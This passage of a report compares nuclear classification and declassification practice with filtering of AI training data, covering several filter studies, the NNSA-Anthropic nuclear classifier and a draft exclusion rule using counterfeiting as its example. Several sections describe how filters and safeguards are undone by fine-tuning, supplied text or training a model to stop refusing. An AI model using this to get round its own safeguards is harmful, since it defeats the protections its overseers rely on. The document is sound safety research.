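| The fact that the plant uses valves | Unclassified |
| The price of one valve | Unclassified |
| The number of valves in the plant | Confidential |
| Details of the valve's seal | Secret |

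Confidential, the lowest of the three classification levels, covers information whose release could cause undue risk. Secret applies if release could cause serious damage, and Top Secret applies if the damage could be exceptionally grave.

With this guide, a reviewer can classify a drawing of the seal without estimating how much a rival would learn from it. She still has to consider what the facts in a document reveal together. An invoice for one valve is unclassified, but an invoice that also gives the total bill for all the plant's valves is Confidential, because anyone can divide the total by the price of one valve to work out how many the plant has.

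### Weighing a topic

Guide writers have to decide what status to give each topic. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* lists six risks and eight benefits of releasing technical information. The Department of Energy drew up the six risks and the first five benefits, and Quist reworded them to cover subjects besides atomic energy. The sixth benefit comes from a 1987 summary of the Department's policy, and Quist added the last two.

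| Risks of release | Benefits of release |
| --- | --- |
| Helping other nations develop new weapons | Faster progress in the American program concerned |
| Helping them improve their weapons | Savings on the cost of secrecy |
| Helping them produce materials for weapons | Technology that American industry can sell |
| Harm to foreign relations, arms control talks or treaty obligations | Help with foreign relations, arms control talks or treaty obligations |
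| Any other effect on national security | More credibility for the classification program |
| Less credibility for the classification program | Public discussion and education |
| | Progress in American science and technology generally |
| | Any other benefit |

Both disclosure and secrecy can damage the government's credibility. Employees who see officials release an important secret for political reasons may become careless with the remaining ones. Quist, in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, suggests that unnecessary secrecy about fallout from nuclear tests helped destroy the public's confidence in the AEC.

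Suppose the valve guide has to specify whether the average life of a seal can be released. Other industries that handle corrosive gases would find the figure useful, but a rival that already had a similar seal could use it to check its own results. Quist lists confirming a rival's data as one of ten kinds of help. The decision therefore requires an estimate of how much the figure would help the rival, which depends on what the rival already knows.

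It also depends on which rival they have in mind. The Soviet Union had mastered uranium enrichment long before, so it would have learned little from American details. The United States still kept some enrichment technology secret, even though its main adversary probably had it, because a country without an enrichment plant could have learned a great deal.

The executive order in force when Quist wrote the chapter did not require officials to consider the benefits of releasing information, although he says they usually did. The AEC's treatment of reactors shows how much those benefits can matter. In 1953 the AEC said it was withholding certain measurements and data on reactor fuel because rivals would need time and unusual facilities to obtain them. It accepted that this would slow American progress. After Congress decided in 1954 that it wanted a nuclear power industry, the AEC began releasing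 most of the information about civilian reactors.

Part 1045's seven criteria cover much of the same ground, and officials also use them to decide whether old topics should stay secret.

### One document's path through review

Suppose an engineer at the enrichment plant writes a report on why the valves keep sticking. Under the Department of Energy's rule, she must protect her draft at the highest classification level it might need. She can keep working on it without a formal review until she sends it outside her working group, files it permanently or leaves it unchanged for more than 180 days.

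The report then goes to a derivative classifier, who must have been trained in the past two years and may decide only in subjects where he has "programmatic expertise". A specialist in naval reactors, for example, should not review a report on enrichment valves. The classifier finds the guide's topic on seals and marks the report Secret. On the front page he adds his name and the guide's title and date, so that anyone who doubts the decision can trace it. If the engineer wants more people to read the rest of the report, she can move the details of the seal to a classified addendum.

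The report also describes a new coating, and no topic in the guide covers it. The classifier is not allowed to decide for himself that a coating is like a seal. He asks the agency's nuclear classification manager, who may know of another guide. If the manager can't find one, the report goes to the Department's Director of Classification.

The Director has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance already classifies the coating and, if so, to supply that guidance. If not, the 90-day limit for classifying new information applies. Until the Director decides, everyone must protect the report as at least Secret. The Director then adds the decision to a guide where appropriate, so that other classifiers won't have to ask about the coating again.

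Publishing the report would require another review, because a derivative classifier can mark a document but normally can't release it. If the engineer wants to describe the coating at a public conference, the Director or another authorized official has to approve it.

If one of her colleagues thinks the coating shouldn't be secret, he is "encouraged and expected" under the rule to challenge the decision. The agency must give him an initial response within 60 days. If the response doesn't satisfy him, or he has had none after 180 days, he can appeal to the Director of Classification, and then once more at a higher level. The rule forbids retaliation. Only people with access to the secret can use this procedure, but anyone may propose that the Department declassify a subject.

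Each agency must also periodically check a sample of its classifiers' decisions. In 2006 GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Department of Energy's internal reviews had found very few misclassified documents. But it also found that the Department chose the documents inconsistently and without enough transparency. Because the results depend on who picks the sample, the low error rate is weaker evidence than it looks.

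The Department must review its guides at least every five years and release information that no longer meets the criteria. In 1995, about 50 people in seven working groups reviewed its entire classification policy. Their work led the Department to declassify many topics. They also recommended abolishing the born-secret doctrine, which Congress has not done. Each group met for only four to six days, mostly to revise drafts written by the Department's classification office. Quist remarks that a skeptic might think this arrangement made large changes less likely.

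### How much to leave to the reviewer

The prohibition on classifying by analogy leaves policy decisions to a few people, but no guide can cover everything that scientists write. The Manhattan Project had this problem as soon as it issued its first declassification guide in March 1946. The Army insisted on applying the guide rigidly, so anything it did not specifically list as unclassified stayed secret.

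John Manley, one of the scientists reviewing documents, objected in a letter of July 11. He wrote that a guide could be either a body of law covering every possible point, which anyone could apply without a scientific background, or "truly a guide", a basis for competent people to exercise judgment consistently. On July 22 the Army assured him that reviewing scientific documents would always require professional competence.

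A possibly embellished story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* illustrates Manley's concern. A security officer reprimanded a physicist for mentioning a secret constant in public. The physicist found the number in the Smyth Report. The officer replied that the report gave it in pounds per square inch, while the physicist had used kilograms per square centimeter, and asked the physicist why he should make things easier for the Russians.

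After the Army let reviewers use their own judgment again, about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents in 1947 and recommended declassifying more than 1,000 of them. This is only weak evidence that the earlier approach had withheld harmless science on a large scale, because the documents were not a random sample. Under the procedure set up in 1946, the head of the laboratory or other organization responsible looked at each document first, and probably sent on few that seemed unlikely to be declassified. Reviewers averaged about ten documents each for the year, which gives a sense of how much attention each document could get.

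That pace could not last as the laboratories produced more papers, so in 1948 the AEC began sorting research by field. It listed areas where scientists were unlikely to produce anything secret, and let laboratory directors release reports in those areas if they found no Restricted Data. By 1949 AEC laboratories were publishing more than half their technical papers this way, without going through the formal declassification system.

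Leaving room for judgment also let officials withhold documents for bad reasons. In 1947 and 1948, AEC program officials told the classification staff not to release documents about the Manhattan Project's radiation experiments on human beings, partly because they were concerned about public relations and lawsuits. Part 1045 now forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment, though a classifier under pressure from managers may find that rule hard to enforce.

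### The mass review of the 1970s

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. A month later the AEC started reviewing its old files to make sure it was not keeping documents secret unnecessarily. By the end of 1978, reviewers had examined about 2.8 million documents and declassified about 1.5 million, or 52 percent.

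At Los Alamos in early 1973, about 25 reviewers went through 388,092 documents in 33 days. Even if nobody took a day off, each reviewed an average of about 470 documents a day, or roughly one a minute for eight hours. In 1947, the average reviewer would have needed almost 50 years to review 470 documents.

The AEC had also relaxed its procedures, requiring one review before releasing a document instead of the usual two. Most reviewers were technical experts without classification experience, and they sometimes released documents outside their own fields. GAO's *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979) attributes the errors to the relaxed procedures, the choice of reviewers, and the failure to have a single group complete the review.

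In May 1978 a visitor without a clearance found a report with significant weapon design information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The Department of Energy, which had taken over from the AEC by then, picked out about 2,000 declassified weapon reports by their titles, checked them and reclassified about 100. A year later the same visitor found another such report while looking for documents that might help the defense in the case against *The Progressive*. A search of the shelves then turned up 14 more reports that were still clearly marked as classified and had been misfiled rather than wrongly declassified.

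The reviewers' error rate is uncertain. The Department estimated it at between 1 and 3 percent for the whole program, which would be between 15,000 and 44,000 documents. The often-cited figure of 6 percent comes from a single group of about 30 boxes that Los Alamos had sent to the National Archives. A historian became worried about some of the contents, and officials who then checked about two-thirds of the boxes found that 6 percent of the documents should have stayed secret. Because these boxes had already worried a historian, they may well have been worse than average.

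The errors undid much of the program's benefit. In 1979 the Department ordered its sites to protect everything the program had released as if it were still secret, until someone could review it again. In 1993, when the Department wanted to release documents quickly, it decided that the second review needed only one reviewer because the 1970s review counted as the first. Quist doubts that it should have counted, because many of the 1970s reviewers lacked the right expertise.

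In the 1990s, the Department kept the two-review rule for other documents and required more training for the second reviewer. By early 1997 it was running 20 large review programs, and Quist, writing several years later, knew of few problems with them. That is encouraging, though nobody seems to have searched the programs' output as thoroughly as other agencies' releases.

### Searching the archives for nuclear secrets

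President Clinton's Executive Order 12958 of 1995 required agencies to declassify historically valuable records once they were 25 years old. The order did not apply to nuclear secrets, but agencies had filed some of these among their diplomatic and military papers. To save time, some agencies released whole series of files after reading only a sample. They missed some nuclear documents that were marked correctly, as well as others with the wrong markings or none.

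In 1998 Congress passed the Kyl-Lott amendment, which required a page-by-page review of such records unless they were "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear secrets. The Department of Energy also began searching records that were already open to the public.

Its reviewers were looking for Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. The latter mainly covers the military use of nuclear weapons, such as stockpile size and where the weapons were stored. The table gives results from five of the searches. The last comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*.

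| Source | Pages examined | Pages with nuclear secrets | Secret pages per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quist, on the 1999 search | 948,000 | 14,890 | About 15,700 |
| Department of Energy | 28 million | 60 | About 2 |
| Department of Energy | 1.28 million | 574 | About 450 |
| Department of Energy, microfilm | 2.59 million | 9 | About 3 |
| Federation of American Scientists, August 2006 | 465,000 | 736 | About 1,600 |

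The rates differ by a factor of several thousand, so a single error rate for "the archives" would mean very little. Sampling failed because secret pages could be so rare. In the collection of 28 million pages, a reviewer who read one page in every hundred could expect to find fewer than one of the 60 secret pages.

Quist gives three reasons why even careful reviewers miss things. Authors put secrets where they don't belong. A report on reactors may contain a paragraph about weapons, and a reviewer trained in reactors might not recognize the secret in it. Some technical secrets are implied so subtly that only an expert would notice them. And people make clerical mistakes when they mark and file documents afterward.

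Sources disagree about how much harm the releases did. The Department of Energy's *Inadvertent Release of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* found compelling evidence in only one case that someone had obtained and used the information. That case concerned the deployment of nuclear weapons in a foreign country in the early 1950s. Steven Aftergood, who ran the Federation of American Scientists' project on government secrecy, said in Government Executive's *Nuclear secrets mistakenly declassified* (2000) that the releases were not "a big deal at all" for the spread of nuclear weapons. He said the locations of storage sites from 30 years earlier would hardly endanger anyone. An Energy Department official had argued that government documents carry more weight than unofficial sources.

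Both had a point. Of the 574 pages in the table's third search, 478 contained Formerly Restricted Data, the category that includes old storage sites. But 96 contained Restricted Data, and the subjects found included weapon design. A spy or terrorist who copied one of those pages would also be unlikely to leave compelling evidence.

By 2006 the Department had reviewed 204 million pages at a cost of nearly $22 million, according to figures that William Burr of the National Security Archive obtained and the Federation of American Scientists published. Burr put the average at about 9 cents a page, although the two totals imply nearly 11. Quist reports that the searches after the first one covered about 184 million pages and found 654 documents, or one for every 280,000 pages. At 9 to 11 cents a page, each discovery cost roughly $25,000 to $31,000. That would be well worth spending to find a document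 on weapon design, but not a list of depots that closed in the 1960s.

These figures don't include the delay for historians, who had to wait for the records. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* criticized this delay after the Department's May 2006 report, which showed an error rate below 0.001 percent. It argued that the Department should manage risk instead of trying to avoid it entirely. That principle is sound, but the low error rate was a poor reason to stop reviewing. The Department's August report, the last in the table, found secrets on about 0.16 percent of the pages, more than 150 times the May rate.

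### When reviewers withdraw too much

The Kyl-Lott searches counted only wrongly released secrets. In 2006 the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, checked whether agencies had also wrongly withdrawn public records. Historians had noticed that documents were disappearing from the open shelves of the National Archives. The office found that agencies had withdrawn more than 25,000 public records since 1995, including records removed in the Department of Energy's searches and in separate CIA and Air Force reviews.

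The auditors examined a sample of the withdrawn records and judged that 64 percent clearly met the standards for classification, 24 percent clearly did not, and 12 percent were questionable. If the sample was representative, agencies had wrongly withdrawn about 6,000 records. They also found that the CIA had withdrawn some records it knew to be unclassified, in order to disguise which ones it was trying to protect.

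The audit covered only withdrawn records, so the 24 percent is not an error rate for classification in general. Reviewers searching for secrets that others have missed will tend to mistake harmless material for secrets. They may also expect more trouble for leaving a secret on the shelf than for removing a harmless memo.

### Classifying by machine

Agencies have more documents than their staff can review. In November 2026 the Defense Department was introducing a new system to help manage a growing volume of classified material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). Software could also help review documents. The Energy Department's Ferret program relied on rules that people had written. A newer approach is to train an algorithm on documents that officials have already classified.

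In 2016, a team that included Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, studied nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. Diplomats had marked each cable as classified or unclassified when they sent it, and the team trained algorithms to predict those markings. Cables about international negotiations, military operations and high-level communications were more likely to be classified. The algorithms could identify 90 percent of the classified cables, with fewer than 11 percent false positives.

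When the researchers examined the mismatches, they found many cables that diplomats had apparently classified too strictly or not strictly enough. An algorithm trained on such markings reproduces the officials' judgments, including their habitual errors, so a high score shows only that its classifications match theirs. The researchers suggested using the technology to make recommendations to officials and called for studies of how often officials agree with one another.

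Those error rates might be good enough for sorting cables, a large share of which were classified, but they are far too high for finding a few secrets in an archive. A program that caught 90 percent of secret documents and wrongly flagged 11 percent of harmless pages would have missed about 65 of the 654 documents found in the 184 million pages. It would also have flagged about 20 million harmless pages for someone to check. Reviewers would have had nearly 90 percent less to read, but only if Congress had accepted the 65 misses.

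For nuclear documents, a program can only advise, because Part 1045 requires a trained person to make the decision.

Other agencies have started using AI to redact records requested by the public, blacking out passages that are exempt from release for reasons such as national security or personal privacy. Yildirim (2026), in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover*, summarizes a *Washington Post* investigation which found that Customs and Border Protection is acquiring a tool from Google, the Interior Department uses tools from Microsoft, and the Justice Department uses tools from Veritone. Requesters can appeal if they think a tool has removed too much, but they have no reason to complain when it removes too little, so the agency has to find those mistakes itself.

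## What existing training-data filters remove and what they achieve

A training corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, so nobody can review it line by line as the Department of Energy does with a requested file. Developers use software instead, and most of the filters they have described select documents by topic or source. With one possible exception, their designers did not try to separate general descriptions from details of critical steps in the way Part 1045 does.

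### A blocklist and a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of a filter. It tested whether removing text on dual-use biology would durably keep that knowledge out of an openly released model. Its definition of hazardous knowledge came from WMDP, a public benchmark whose biology questions cover subjects close to bioweapons but are harmless enough to publish. The benchmark comes with 24,453 papers on those subjects and 66,360 on general biology.

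The first stage is a blocklist. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the sensitive papers, then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk. The team also dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. A random sample of 100 includes many virus names, but also "bioinformatics", "memory b cells" and "immunosuppressive therapies". The list therefore covers the vocabulary of a field, and any document containing two or more of its terms goes to the second stage, however general the document is.

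On a labeled test set, the blocklist caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 69 percent, meaning it flagged about 69 percent of the harmless documents. The rate is so high partly because the test set included many biology papers and web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. In the main corpus, it flagged 8.4 percent of the 410 million documents, or about 35 million, so its false-positive rate there can't be much higher than 8.4 percent.

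The second stage is a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, which reads only what the blocklist flags. Both stages together used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model. The team resolved doubtful cases in favor of removal. The language model that labeled some of the examples had instructions to count borderline text as hazardous, and the classifier rejected a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would have removed less than 1 percent of the main corpus. The team released a model trained that way, but their results do not include its scores. (Like a classification office, they also redacted their criteria and kept the removed text to themselves.)

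They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The "strong" filter discarded everything the blocklist flagged. The "weak" filter did the same for most of training but used the classifier in the final phase, when the corpus contained more scientific papers.

| Test | Random guessing | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
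| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 25% | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, each answer scored separately | 25% | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 25% | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | – | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The multiple-choice test leaves out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. The second test makes guessing harder because the model can't compare the options, and the filtered models did about as well as chance on it.

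Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, and safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the sensitive papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and report substantial resistance throughout. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which quickly undid another safeguard, restored none of the missing knowledge.

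However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of a ten-thousand-step run at about $50 and treat such a run as enough to reverse the filter. O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing is cheap but think that good data may be the real obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

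The filter also fails if someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models performed well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's processing of harmful subjects, prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore look up much of what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, but the model could still help someone who would not understand the search results alone.

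### What a 33 percent reduction means

Anthropic's experiment may be the one exception to selecting by topic, because its main classifiers worked from a written constitution describing harmful content. The published account doesn't include the constitution, so outsiders can't tell how far it distinguishes specific instructions from general science.

Chen and colleagues compared six methods. The one that used the least compute searched for names on a list of hazardous items. Another flagged documents that a model specialized in hazardous text predicted much better than an ordinary model did. The most accurate had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large commercial model, judge each document using the constitution. It achieved an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged documents that really are hazardous. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labeled examples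 scored 0.94.

Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the small model did the scanning. When the team added Sonnet as a second step, models trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained with no filter, although the filter was meant to make them do worse. The likely reason is that Claude wrote the documents used to test the classifiers, and these differ from real web pages and papers. As with the diplomatic cables, a high score showed only that the classifier agreed with the labels.

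The small model alone gave the best result. It reduced accuracy on hazardous questions by 33 percent "relative" to a random baseline, which means the filtered model lost a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The questions had four options, so guessing would get 25 percent right. The unfiltered model got 33.7 percent right and the filtered model got 30.8 percent, so the advantage fell from 8.7 points to 5.8.

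The relative figure is a fair measure of lost knowledge because a model that only guesses still scores about 25 percent. By the same measure, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42 and 50 percent of the advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice test. But the unfiltered Anthropic model scored so little above chance that the experiment provides little evidence about filtering a model that could answer most of the questions.

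### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole article even if only one paragraph is sensitive. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests the equivalent of redaction, which is filtering individual tokens. It uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tries to remove it while preserving biology. One sample document praises hydroponic farming and mentions that it reduces the risk of food poisoning. A token filter can hide the words about food poisoning and leave the text about farming.

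They tested two versions of the filter. In the first, the model could read the medical words but did not learn to predict them. In the second, it could not read them either, because a blank marker replaced them in the text. "Virus" may refer to a disease or to malicious software, so they built a classifier that reads the text in both directions to decide from context which words are medical.

In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering consistently reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. The gap was wider at 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size trained. After the second kind of token filtering, a model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth after document filtering.

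Measuring how well models predict medical text makes the two filtering methods look more different than they are in practice. On two medical licensing and entrance exams, models trained with either kind of filter scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on scores in other sciences.

Token filtering also made it easier to teach a model to refuse. After the same refusal training, the model trained on text with blank markers refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

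These results depend on good labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabeled some words, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A lower threshold can compensate, especially in larger models, but it makes the model somewhat worse at every subject. Their classifier was also built to identify medical knowledge, which is not quite the same as the text that makes a model good at medicine. It was more precise than a document filter, but it still separated text by topic.

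### What developers say about released models

Companies disclose much less about the filters on the models they release. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material among the content that OpenAI's classifiers filter out of training data. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company reused those filters for its open-weight models, with particular attention to hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Neither document gives the amount removed or an error rate.

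OpenAI's researchers published one test, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that the company also roughly halved the text from several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, after training both to stop refusing. If the reduction had worked, gpt-oss should have scored worse than o4-mini on biology, but its scores were in line with its general ability.

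This is weak evidence against filtering. The two models differed in other ways, and the comparison mainly tests the halving of biology data, not the filter for hazardous text. A model trained on half as many biology papers has still been trained on a great many. Still, the result shows that a developer can't assume that cutting data on a subject has made its model less capable in it.

Other developers' filters may not target weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content and personal data, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for future training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers often omit how much data they filtered and how much computing power they used, which makes their methods hard to compare.

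### Selecting by source

Some filters remove everything from a particular source instead of judging its content. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) removed whole collections of papers. Their nuclear physics collection came partly from the Department of Energy's public research repository, and their virology collection from a database of biomedical papers. They trained models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects as model size increased.

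They also tested filtering with only half the training data labeled, which makes a filter miss about half the material it should remove. The resulting models predicted text on the subjects the filter was meant to remove as well as the unfiltered model had after 85 percent of its training, so catching half the material gave the developer much less than half the benefit.

Roland and colleagues propose an alternative to filtering that works better when labels are missing. During training, the model stores much of what it learns about each sensitive subject in a separate module, which the developer can switch off for the public and leave on for trusted users. Unlike filtering, this would let developers give information to some people and refuse it to others, as export regimes do.

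Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, and left out every viral protein. Database entries name the source organism, so applying this filter takes almost no judgment. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, the filter clearly reduced performance on viral proteins and hardly affected performance on others. But at the largest size, most of the loss was in one viral family, the retroviruses, and several other families showed almost none. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored performance for at most about $80 of computing.

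### Whether a model can work out what is missing

The blocklist and the source filters leave most of science in the corpus, from which a capable model might infer some of what they removed. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested this with harmless skills. In one experiment, they trained chess models only on games in which neither king was ever in check. When these models first faced a check, they ranked the human player's move first among the legal replies in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for models trained on ordinary games. The filtered models were much worse at recognizing which replies were legal, but they had learned from the rest of chess how to judge which moves are good.

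This is a rediscovery test with a model in place of the college laboratory. It suggests that a model can partly reconstruct a rule connected to everything else it has learned, but it doesn't show that a model could reconstruct a laboratory technique, which may depend on facts that appear nowhere else.

Marosi and Antal also give a formula for a filter that misses some examples. If the filter leaves a fraction *f* of the training examples for a skill, then for models that have made the same general progress:

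odds of success = *f* × (odds with all the examples) + (1 − *f*) × (odds with none)

Suppose a model trained on everything succeeds 90 percent of the time (odds of 9 to 1), and a model trained with no examples of the skill succeeds half the time (odds of 1 to 1). A filter that catches 90 percent of the examples leaves *f*, the fraction that remains, at 0.1. The odds are then 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, or a success rate of about 64 percent. The formula predicted results well for responding to check in chess and for recalling the capitals of countries, but other skills needed adjustments.

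Related material also contributes to the skill. Removing other chess positions with an exposed king from training cut the rest of the corpus's contribution to the skill by 63 percent, while removing random positions cut it by 19 to 33 percent. This gives some support to the 1940s reviewers who wanted a "buffer area" around the central secrets. Removing only a few critical details is less effective because the surrounding text helps the model fill the gap.

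The missing skill also takes less training to restore as a model improves. One model with 7 billion parameters was trained on only 3 percent of the usual material on Rust, a programming language. It later recovered half of its lost accuracy with about 2 percent of the training that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Even so, chess models that had never learned a skill needed 5 to 20 times as much training to acquire it as models that had learned it and then had it removed.

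Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with scale but also easier to undo, at least as a share of the original training. Maiwald and colleagues found that it became harder to undo with scale, perhaps because they trained models of every size on the same amount of data. Another technique may make filtering harder to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that actively made the model worse at medicine. At 1 billion parameters, their model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model that had only been filtered to catch up with an unfiltered one.

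The largest models in these controlled comparisons have about 7 billion parameters, and none of the experiments tested a model that reasons at length before answering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, at which point filtering would stop becoming more effective with scale and start becoming less effective.

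### Which harmless science is lost

Developers usually check whether filtering has harmed the model's other abilities by using general tests and questions from neighboring sciences. The table lists what they found and what they did not measure separately.

| Filter | Selects by | Harmless science affected | Not measured separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Topic vocabulary, then a classifier | Small drop in general knowledge with the blocklist alone | Virology and medical genetics |
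| Chen and colleagues | Written description of harmful content | Chemistry and biology, if the threshold is too aggressive | Nuclear physics and engineering |
| Rathi and Radford | Topic, word by word | Slight loss in biology | Fields next to a real weapons subject |
| Roland and colleagues | Source collection | All the papers in the removed fields, by design | Neighbors such as medical physics |
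| Maiwald and colleagues | Organism | Proteins of harmless viruses, by design | Practical uses such as vaccine design |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Classifiers, plus less biology data | None visible in biology scores | The effect of the classifiers alone |

The first gap in the table concerns virology and medical genetics, which O'Brien and colleagues left out of their special biology and non-biology scores because those subjects overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. The overall MMLU score includes them, but only as two subjects among 57, so a model could become much less useful to a virology student with little change in its score. The tests are also mostly exam questions, and a model could pass a college biology exam and still be less useful to someone running a vaccine laboratory.

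Most of this evidence is about broad fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviors. None of these experiments removed only a field's critical steps while keeping its general principles, so they can't show whether a filter modeled on the nuclear rule would work.

### A nuclear classifier for conversations

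In 2025 Anthropic described a classifier it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The classifier screens users' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for signs that someone is seeking help with a nuclear weapon. This is the closest that nuclear officials have come to helping write a training-data filter, but the classifier has no effect on what Claude learned in pretraining.

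Because the NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic could not share users' conversations, they worked from a list of risk indicators. NNSA staff drew up the list after testing Claude models in a secure environment for a year, and wrote it at a level they could share with Anthropic. The indicators distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of artificial prompts to test it. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the right answers, and Anthropic made corrections. This let the officials help correct the classifier without explaining which secrets lay behind an indicator.

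In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the prompts must therefore have been harmful, whereas nuclear conversations of any kind are rare in real use. The small share of harmless prompts also makes the absence of false positives weaker evidence of reliability. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1 harmless prompt in 100 would still have a better than 40 percent chance of flagging none of them.

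The classifier produced some false positives when Anthropic began using it on a share of real conversations. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarizes groups of flagged conversations, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running. The company judged that the classifier worked well but gave no error rates for real conversations, so outsiders cannot tell how often it flags legitimate users, such as students of reactor engineering.

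## Writing an exclusion rule for training data

Existing filters mostly select text by topic or source, so a developer who wants to remove only a subject's critical details has to write a new kind of rule. Export control and classification already provide much of the method for drafting one. Counterfeiting is a harmless subject for testing that method. Suppose a developer wants a model that knows about printing, money and the history of forgery but can't help anyone make a banknote that a shop would accept.

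### Naming the capability

The rule should begin with what the developer wants to stop a user from doing, such as "producing notes that pass a cashier's inspection". A filter for the whole subject of counterfeiting would also remove museum catalogs and detective novels. The EAR's definition of "required" technology is a good precedent because it ties control to a level of performance. Film-prop money that looks real only from across a room would not pass a cashier's inspection, so instructions for making it can stay in the training data.

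The developer should also decide which users it is worried about. The text matters most to people with some skill and equipment, because a skilled printer with a workshop needs little help from a model, and a teenager with an office printer couldn't use most of the help.

A developer can't apply the export rules' questions about destination and end use, because it can't know who will use the model. A developer that relies on exam questions may also not notice that it chose the wrong capability to exclude. The filtered model could fail the exam and still help a tester make a passable note, so the developer should test the task itself, or a safe part of it.

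### Choosing a default for each part of the corpus

Very few documents in a general corpus concern banknotes, so the sensible default is the Munitions List's, which leaves everything free unless it is listed. A few sources may need a different default. If a web forum exists mainly for forgers to trade advice, the developer can hold back the whole forum until someone has reviewed it. The AEC likewise set different defaults for different fields of research in 1948.

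Leaving a doubtful source out of training data does less harm than restricting it by law. People can still read the forum, and the developer can add it when training the next model, whereas removing knowledge from a trained model is difficult. But a list of excluded sources could keep growing, as the government's stock of secrets has. Each source on the list therefore needs a date for returning to the corpus unless someone justifies keeping it out.

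If the default is too open, the filtered model will do well on a dangerous task that no topic in the rule covers. If it is too strict, the model will get worse at neighboring subjects such as commercial printing.

### Pairing what to remove with what to keep

The nuclear rule's lists of presumptions suggest a format. The developer writes each topic to remove next to the harmless topic that most resembles it:

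| Remove | Keep | What separates them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions for reproducing a security feature well enough to pass inspection | What the feature looks like and how to check it | Level of detail |
| Ink and paper recipes principally useful for imitating banknotes | The chemistry of ink and paper | Exclusive use |
| Fixes for the faults that usually give forgeries away | Fixes for ordinary printing faults | Critical steps |
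| Accounts of which forgeries passed which machines, and why | News and court reports that don't reveal how a forgery passed | Particular results |

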